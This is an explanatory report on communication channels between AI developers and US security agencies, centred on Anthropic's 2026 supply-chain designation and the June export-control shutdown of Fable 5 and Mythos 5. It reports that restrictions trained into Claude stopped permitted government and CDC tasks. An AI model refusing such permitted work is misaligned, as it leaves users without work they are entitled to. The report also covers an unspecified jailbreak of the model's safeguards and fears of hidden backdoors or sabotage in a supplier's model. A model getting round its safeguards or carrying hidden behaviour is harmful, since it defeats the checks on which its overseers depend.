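# Standing communication channels between AI developers and security agencies

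## What is a standing channel, and what drastic measures could it prevent?

A standing communication channel is an agreed way for two organisations to reach each other before they have a dispute. It has named contacts, rules of use and regular communication. Rival governments have kept such channels for decades, mostly to prevent an accident or a misread manoeuvre from growing into a war. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, could use similar channels with security agencies, meaning the defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and export-control bodies that can act against a company on national-security grounds.

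On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US developer Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national anywhere in the world unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls eighteen days later, on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

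The two sides disagree about what went wrong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and called the situation a misunderstanding. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release before sending the letter. A standing channel to the right official might have prevented the eighteen-day disruption if Anthropic's account is right, but by the official's account the two sides had already talked and disagreed.

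### Five forms of channel

The five forms differ in what they carry, who staffs them and how often anyone uses them.

- A hotline is a direct, permanently available link between designated decision-makers or their duty officers. It carries urgent questions and explanations. Real use is rare, so the staff have to keep testing it (on the Washington–Moscow link, every hour).
- A notification system carries messages in an agreed format about an event or an intended action. Between governments that might be a missile launch; for a developer it might be a model release or a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An office on each side sends and receives the messages, and the traffic is routine.
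- A deconfliction line lets two organisations that operate in the same space avoid harming each other by accident, without any agreement on aims. Operational staff run it, often daily for as long as the operations last. An agency that probes a model through undercover accounts, for instance, could use one to keep the developer's abuse team from treating the probe as an attack.
- A periodic review is a scheduled meeting, typically once or twice a year, at which both sides go through past incidents and correct their rules. The people who handled the incidents attend, usually with lawyers and more senior officials.
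- A resident liaison or examiner works inside the other organisation, or next to it, all year round. A liaison carries background knowledge, such as who decides what and how worried people really are, and sees what the host chooses to show. An examiner has a legal right to look. US bank supervisors have long kept resident examiners at the largest banks.

Each form needs a contact point, the person or office that receives the messages. The contact may have no authority to decide anything. A duty officer who can wake the right deputy secretary is still useful, but a developer that assumes the duty officer has the deputy secretary's authority will wrongly think it has settled something.

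Ad hoc negotiation differs from a standing channel because it starts after a problem has arisen. Anthropic's people held virtual meetings with officials once the models were off, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that "intense, daily talks" followed. Earlier contact does not by itself amount to a standing channel either. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch, but the company says that on the day of the letter it had received the government's evidence only verbally.

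Lobbying is an attempt to change what the government wants. A standing channel carries facts and intentions in both directions, and it should work the same way whether or not the two sides like each other's policies. (The same vice-president may well do both jobs, which is a problem of its own.)

Regulation binds every company in its scope and comes with penalties, whereas the first four forms of channel only oblige participants to send and answer messages and attend meetings. The examiner is a borderline case, because examiners normally get their access from a regulator's powers. A channel also can't replace general rules. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that major policy increasingly arrives in private letters to individual companies, when it should be made through transparent rules that apply to all of them. More private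 conversation would not address that complaint and could make the problem worse.

### What the US government can do to a developer

A drastic measure has serious downsides and is hard to reverse. The US government can take at least six such measures, which leave very different amounts of time for a conversation.

| Measure | Legal basis | Speed | Company's chance to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain-risk designation (defence) | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Once the secretary has made a written finding and notified Congress | None in the statute |
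| Supply-chain-risk designation (any agency) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | After notice and reply; at once if urgent | 30 days, beforehand or (if urgent) afterwards; then a petition to the D.C. Circuit |
| "Is informed" letter | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | On receipt | None beforehand; a licence application or lawsuit afterwards |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | On receipt of a priority order | A few grounds for rejecting the order |
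| Contract termination | The contract and procurement rules | On written notice | A claim for costs |
| Seizure with compensation | Fifth Amendment, probably plus an act of Congress | Unclear | A court fight over authority and price |

A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it shuts the supplier out of some or all defence contracting. Two statutes authorize it. The older one, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary of Defense or a service secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and notify committees of Congress. The supplier has no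 right to advance notice or to respond. If the secretary also decides to limit disclosure of the reasons, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest, as it usually could. Until December 2024, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then replaced that requirement with consultation, so fewer people now have to agree to an exclusion.

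The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act gives a supplier more protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency must tell the supplier that it is considering an exclusion, share what it can of its reasons, and allow 30 days for a response. The agency must also keep that notice confidential until it decides. So the law already contains something close to a private notice period, the time between announcing an intended measure and carrying it out. But an agency head who finds an "urgent national security interest" may act before hearing the supplier's response.

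The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) used both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The measure also affects defence contractors, who must report within three business days if they discover that they used an excluded product on a contract. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court rejected the company's due-process claim because the Department had notified it promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. After that ruling, a developer cannot count on getting the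 30 days before it is excluded.

An "is informed" letter is faster still. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, uses it to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule would normally need. The bureau had earlier sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to model* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the July hearing that these letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. A company therefore cannot assume that a friendly contact at the Pentagon will hear about a letter in time to object.

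The legal basis for applying such a letter to a running AI model is doubtful. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 based on the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call a prompt and its answer a "release" of technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on such grounds within two weeks. These objections did not keep the models on in the meantime, and Lutnick's letter threatened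 criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.

Whereas the other instruments forbid supply, the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned this wartime law into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order on a few grounds, including that the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage restrictions are such terms. It is much less clear that the act could make a company retrain a model or remove a safeguard.

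Contract termination is the most ordinary of the six measures. Agencies usually reserve the right to end a contract without alleging any fault, and the company can then claim costs but cannot keep the work. Termination becomes drastic when it extends across the government, as in February 2026, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out.

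Seizure is the least likely measure. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including company stock, if it pays just compensation. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that Anthropic's planned share structure gives control of the company to two special shares with no claim on its economic value. A government that took only those two shares might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to list. Shareholders would sue, perhaps arguing that a president needs approval from Congress first. Porcaro thinks a seizure is unlikely any time soon.

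### What a developer can do to the government

Developers have drastic measures of their own, though they rest mostly on contract and on control of the product.

The mildest drastic measure a developer can take is to refuse a use of its model. The developer can reverse a refusal in an afternoon, but an agency that has built the model into its work may see the refusal as a threat. The D.C. Circuit judges gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. That dispute left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

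Withdrawal of access is harsher because users lose the service at once. It can happen without anyone at the company making a decision that day. Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model itself, and the court found that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. To the user, a model that declines halfway through a job looks much like a supplier that has withdrawn its service, so it would help to have a duty officer at the developer who could explain the difference.

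A public accusation can be made quickly and cannot be taken back. Anthropic published its objections to the June directive on the night it complied. On the government side, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Accusations can also lead to further measures. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation had been retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

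Litigation is slower, but a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, so a developer that would rather talk first has limited time to do so. Anthropic filed two suits within a week of the Department's letters.

The last measure is release without notice, where an agency learns of a new capability at the same time as the public and the country's adversaries. The Fable launch was not an example, because joint testing took place beforehand. The official complained that Anthropic had released the model over an objection, which no notification system would have prevented.

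### How to tell whether a channel works

A standing channel succeeds if it reduces needless drastic measures without delaying justified ones. A measure is needless if a milder step would have met the same legitimate concern in the time available, and justified if none would. The findings on "less intrusive measures" in both supply-chain statutes rest on much the same idea. A channel can prevent needless measures that result from missing or wrong information. It will do little about those driven by spite or a wish to make an example of someone, which are for courts and Congress to remedy.

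The second half of the measure matters as much as the first. A rule that required a month of talks before any export-control letter would reduce the number of letters, but it would also delay urgent ones. Sacks said the Fable flaw could yield a working cyber weapon, and if he was right, a month would have been far too long to wait. It would also be too long for a developer that discovers an attacker using its model and has to cut off access that night.

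Counting needless measures is harder than defining them. The quick end of the June controls, for example, does not show whether they were needed. The controls did harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives protested that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic also maintained that the flaws in question were minor and that other public models could find them. But when Lutnick began to restore access on 26 June, he wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, which suggests that the block had secured some safeguards. Settling the question would require a record of what each side knew, when it knew it, and which milder steps it had considered. The supply-chain statutes require agencies to tell Congress at least which milder steps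 they considered, but Lutnick's letter did not even explain why the restrictions were necessary.

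## How did disputes between AI developers and the US government escalate in 2026?

The two most serious disputes of 2026 involved Anthropic. The first grew out of a contract negotiation that lasted months before the Pentagon excluded the company. In the second, an order took two models offline only about a day after a phone call about a security flaw.

### The negotiation with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and relations were good. The Department's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser terms than the public and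 could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those limits. The two men therefore had a direct channel, and each knew what the other wanted.

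Amodei gave practical reasons for both limits. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic had also concluded from its tests that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. In January, Amodei assured Michael that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and were not a criticism of how the Department runs its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. But Anthropic also had reasons that did not depend on test results. It told the court that giving up the limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded.

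The closest thing to a hotline in the dispute came up at a meeting on 4 December. Michael later recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get authorization for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably saw this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a claim to an "approval role" in military operations, and in March he listed it among his reasons for calling the company a security risk. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits. Still, Michael's reaction suggests that an agency will probably resent a channel that requires it to ask a supplier for permission, even if it might welcome one for warning or questioning the supplier.

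On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have departed from the secretary's policy.

Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject again in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth said the Department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". People familiar with the talks described both positions to reporters, and Amodei and Michael worried in their emails about the "noise".

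### From the ultimatum to the letters

On 24 February, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Department had many other suppliers and none would ever hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

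These threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. They also left out the milder option of changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The company now had three days to accept the terms in full or face a drastic measure.

Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted, though he accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Because the refusal was public, neither he nor Hegseth could easily back down unnoticed.

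At 3:47 pm on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do any business with the company, a ban that government lawyers later conceded no statute authorized. Hegseth called the decision final, and agencies with no military role, such as the Office of Personnel Management, blocked Claude immediately. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

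Even so, Michael and Amodei kept negotiating. On 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed. Hegseth relied on it for his formal finding the next day, and his letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time.

The official who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat was also close to a deal with it. Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating with the company privately while punishing it publicly. The line between Michael and Amodei stayed open throughout, but it did not stop the designation, because Trump and Hegseth had already announced their decision. Michael's double role, as the Department's negotiator with Anthropic and the assessor of its risk, made things worse. The Department's regulations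 assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said that his office had taken over such work for AI.

On 4 March the press published another damaging message, an internal post from 27 February in which Amodei had accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about their deal. The next day, Amodei (2026) apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and described recent talks with the Department as productive. He also pointed out that the letter was far narrower than Hegseth's post. As he read it, the exclusion covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Department contracts, and contractors could keep using Claude for everything else. Hegseth's post had already done harm by then. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, many of them confused or afraid, and the company estimated that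 the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Department's main objection was to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. Even so, a phrase like "mass surveillance" is open to interpretation, and a commander who depended on Claude might have to argue with a company about its meaning in the middle of an operation. Hegseth also argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not unelected technology executives.

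Thayer (2026) defends the Department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He worries about a supplier that stays in the military's systems, becomes essential to its work and still reserves control over lawful uses. The military then cannot be sure what it will be able to do.

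In his memorandum, Michael turned the objection into a security risk. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Claude might degrade as Anthropic added new data, and that its inner workings could hide biases or back doors. If Anthropic thought that the Department had crossed one of its lines, he wrote, it might disable or alter the model during a war. He gave four reasons why the risk had grown. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, it had asked for an approval role, and it had used private talks for publicity. Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the existing terms allowed it. (An unnamed executive had raised the matter with a software vendor that supported the operation.)

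Some of these worries had a basis. The D.C. Circuit found that restrictions trained into Claude had interrupted government work, and in 2025 a commercial version refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Nobody can inspect a large model and certify that it contains no hidden behaviour, either. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

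### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic's California case dealt with the 27 February posts and the designation under the older statute, and its Washington case dealt with the exclusion under the 2018 act.

| Date in 2026 | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the measures for the time being | |
| 2 April | The government appeals to the Ninth Circuit but seeks no emergency stay | |
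| 8 April | | The judges refuse to suspend the exclusion but speed up the case |
| 19 May | | The judges hear argument |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The judges uphold the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The March injunction left the Department free to use lawful means to stop buying from Anthropic. Michael still called the order "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

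In her August ruling, Lin based her finding of retaliation partly on timing. The two limits had been in force for two years, but nobody in the Department called them a security risk until the dispute had reached the press. The measures also went far beyond what any plausible military risk could justify, since they covered agencies with no role in national security. The older statute did not fit Anthropic either. It concerns an adversary who might secretly sabotage a system, and Lin saw no reason to treat a supplier that openly holds out for contract terms as one.

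She also found that nobody had seriously considered milder steps. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none contained the required discussion of such steps. That discussion would have been the best evidence on whether the measure was needless, so its absence makes the question much harder to answer.

The D.C. Circuit judges gave the Department much more latitude. In April, they refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. He found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Department's systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.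 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority in that ruling relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply-chain risk, which creates more uncertainty for contractors.

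Neither case is necessarily over. The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear Anthropic's challenge. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Its earlier appeal against the injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Anthropic has defeated the designation under the older statute, but the exclusion under the 2018 act stands.

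Anthropic and the government stayed in contact despite the lawsuits. In April, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model with unusual cybersecurity skills, before giving outside organizations access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible joint work. The National Security Agency, part of the Department, began using the model around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites.

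### Three days from launch to shutdown

By June, Anthropic was in regular contact with much of the government. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists recent work with the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national-security agencies on the approach behind a new executive order on frontier AI.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and had met no objection. This contradicts the official who complained that Anthropic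 had released the model over an objection. Without a written record of notices and replies, an outsider can't tell which of them is right. One office may also have objected while another did not.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

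The two sides describe Friday differently, though both accounts could be true. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national-security threat, without saying what the threat was. Amodei and his colleagues spoke to officials again after learning that export controls were coming. They argued that the technique was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems.

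On Thursday night, the government could still have asked its own testers and Anthropic to check the report together. Early on Friday, Anthropic could have paused Fable for the weekend, though interrupting a three-day-old launch would have been embarrassing. A 90-minute deadline left no time for a joint investigation, and when it passed, the administration turned to a legal order.

Lutnick's letter arrived late that afternoon. The ban on access covered citizens of both allied and rival countries, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. The letter included no details of the flaw, so Anthropic had to rely on a report it believed was the basis of the order to infer what the government had seen.

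Users everywhere lost both models by about 10 pm because the ban took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality. Billing addresses show only where customers live, so blocking other countries would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access, in breach of the order.

The shutdown may have suited the government's purpose better than the ban Lutnick ordered. David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and return Fable to general release, and officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest tool, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. If the flaw was dangerous, an American criminal could have exploited it as easily as a foreign one. But even a day or two of notice might have spared some low-risk users. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government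 allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent those two weeks reviewing the report. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. The classifier blocks the technique in the report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

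At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and to share its fixes for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. The team would be close to a duty office, giving Amazon or the government someone to alert on a night like 11 June.

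The government now seemed to have a role in approving AI models. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration first. Another person described the result as de facto licensing.

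In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company did so without an order. A company that agrees to a request can choose how to restrict access, and either side can end the arrangement without a lawsuit or a licence. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because holding back a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product that customers have already built into their work. Companies are also under more pressure to agree to a request when the government can issue an order if they refuse.

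### Was one dispute about terms and the other about a fact?

The record only partly supports the simple reading that more talk would have been useless in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic but valuable in the June dispute. On that reading, the Pentagon and Anthropic talked at length and disagreed about terms, whereas the two sides in June disagreed about a fact, how dangerous the flaw was.

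The Pentagon dispute began over terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and after three months of emails each side understood the other's position. But the government's formal justification depended on a factual mistake. Lin found that Michael's memorandum rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Once the Department has installed a Claude model in its systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. Each update is a completely new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use.

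Nobody had asked Anthropic about this, even though Michael and Amodei had been writing to each other since December. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael still said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in future updates.

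An earlier correction probably would not have prevented the designation. Hegseth announced it before Michael finished the memorandum, so the mistake can't have led him to that decision unless he had already made it too. Amodei had also corrected one of the Department's worries before 27 February by telling it that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation, but Michael still listed the episode as a reason for distrust. If Lin is right that the security argument was a pretext, better information would have improved the memorandum without changing the result. However, she refused to assume that a chance to respond would have made no difference, and an accurate assessment might have made an ordinary contract termination look sufficient.

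The government's lawyers later came to rely on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, whatever the contract allowed. This argument fits neither description. As Lin noted, it implies that accepting the Department's terms on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that the Department tests every model before using it, but researchers have not yet established how reliably such tests would catch deliberate sabotage. Until they do, the Department has to decide how far to trust its supplier.

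The June dispute was more clearly about a fact, and later tests favoured Anthropic. Several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down. But the company also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could have had his own staff check the report before he sent the letter.

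Anthropic and the government also disagreed about what should follow from a flaw of that size. Anthropic maintained that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a model, since every model has some. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have helped the two sides agree on how serious Amazon's finding was, but they would still have needed a rule about whether the model should stay available while they worked out the score.

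## Which causes of escalation can communication remove?

The June shutdown hurt both Anthropic and the government, and a fix agreed over the phone would have been better for everyone. Political scientists have long studied the similar question of why governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders fight when a peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the cost), so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Because fighting is wasteful, some such split nearly always exists. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why leaders may still fail to agree on one. A side may have private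 information and a reason to misstate it, or it may be unable to commit itself to keeping the bargain.

Neither answer applies only to war. Fearon points out that economists explain costly lawsuits in much the same way, by what each litigant privately knows about the strength of its case. But he deliberately leaves out human error and domestic politics, which also matter in disputes between developers and agencies.

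### Private information

A state knows more than its rival does about its own strength and willingness to fight. If two states dispute $100, war would cost each of them $20, and both are certain of winning, then each expects $80 from war and no split can satisfy both. They could remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff to get a better deal.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with a British mediation proposal so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29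 July, when backing down had become much harder. The ambassadors were in contact throughout the crisis, but their governments had good reasons to mislead each other.

Fearon uses a small model to show why talk fails in such cases. State A must decide how much to demand from state B without knowing whether B would fight. Before A decides, B can announce what it would fight over. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, true or false, it will say whatever leads to the smallest demand. A knows this, so it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

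A message is believable only if a liar would hesitate to send it, either because sending it requires some sacrifice or risk or because the receiver can check it. A state that does not want to fight, for example, will be reluctant to mobilize troops because doing so could start a war. That same danger makes checking the much better method where it is possible. In June, Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities without any bypass. Government testers could have checked this by giving those models the same code. A general assurance that Fable was safe would have been much harder to check. Anthropic, the US government and outside testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities), but such a jailbreak could still exist.

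Sometimes one side cannot prove its point without giving away something valuable. Before attacking Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew from good intelligence that their chances were much better than the Russians believed. They might have won concessions by explaining how they planned to win, but doing so would have made the plan less likely to work. An agency with a classified source and a developer with trade secrets have a similar problem. A standing channel can help if both sides have already cleared the right people and agreed how to handle secrets, but it will not make either side willing to share everything.

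Regular contact can also make honesty worthwhile. Fearon notes that his result changes if the parties deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to build reputations. A developer that has honestly reported twenty small flaws, each confirmed by the agency's own tests, would put its reputation at risk by lying about the next one. A hotline that nobody uses for five years creates no such record. Even a developer with a good record might still lie if the truth would block a major launch.

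Communication alone can remove a cause of escalation when neither side gains by lying. Fearon describes a situation in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and he thinks communication would easily solve it. An agency and a developer are in a similar position when the developer mistakes the agency's undercover test of a model for a real attack, because neither wants the mistake to continue.

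### Inability to commit

Two sides can understand each other perfectly and still fail to agree, because one of them would later have a reason to break the deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. He explains preventive war similarly, arguing that a declining state may attack because its rival will demand more once stronger and cannot credibly promise not to.

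Part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic fits this pattern. As the military builds Claude into more of its work, it depends more on Anthropic, which strengthens Anthropic's bargaining position. Anthropic can promise not to exploit that position, but the promise would have to cover models it has not yet trained. Anthropic also had reason to doubt the Pentagon, which had asked it to drop every restriction only months after signing an agreement with it.

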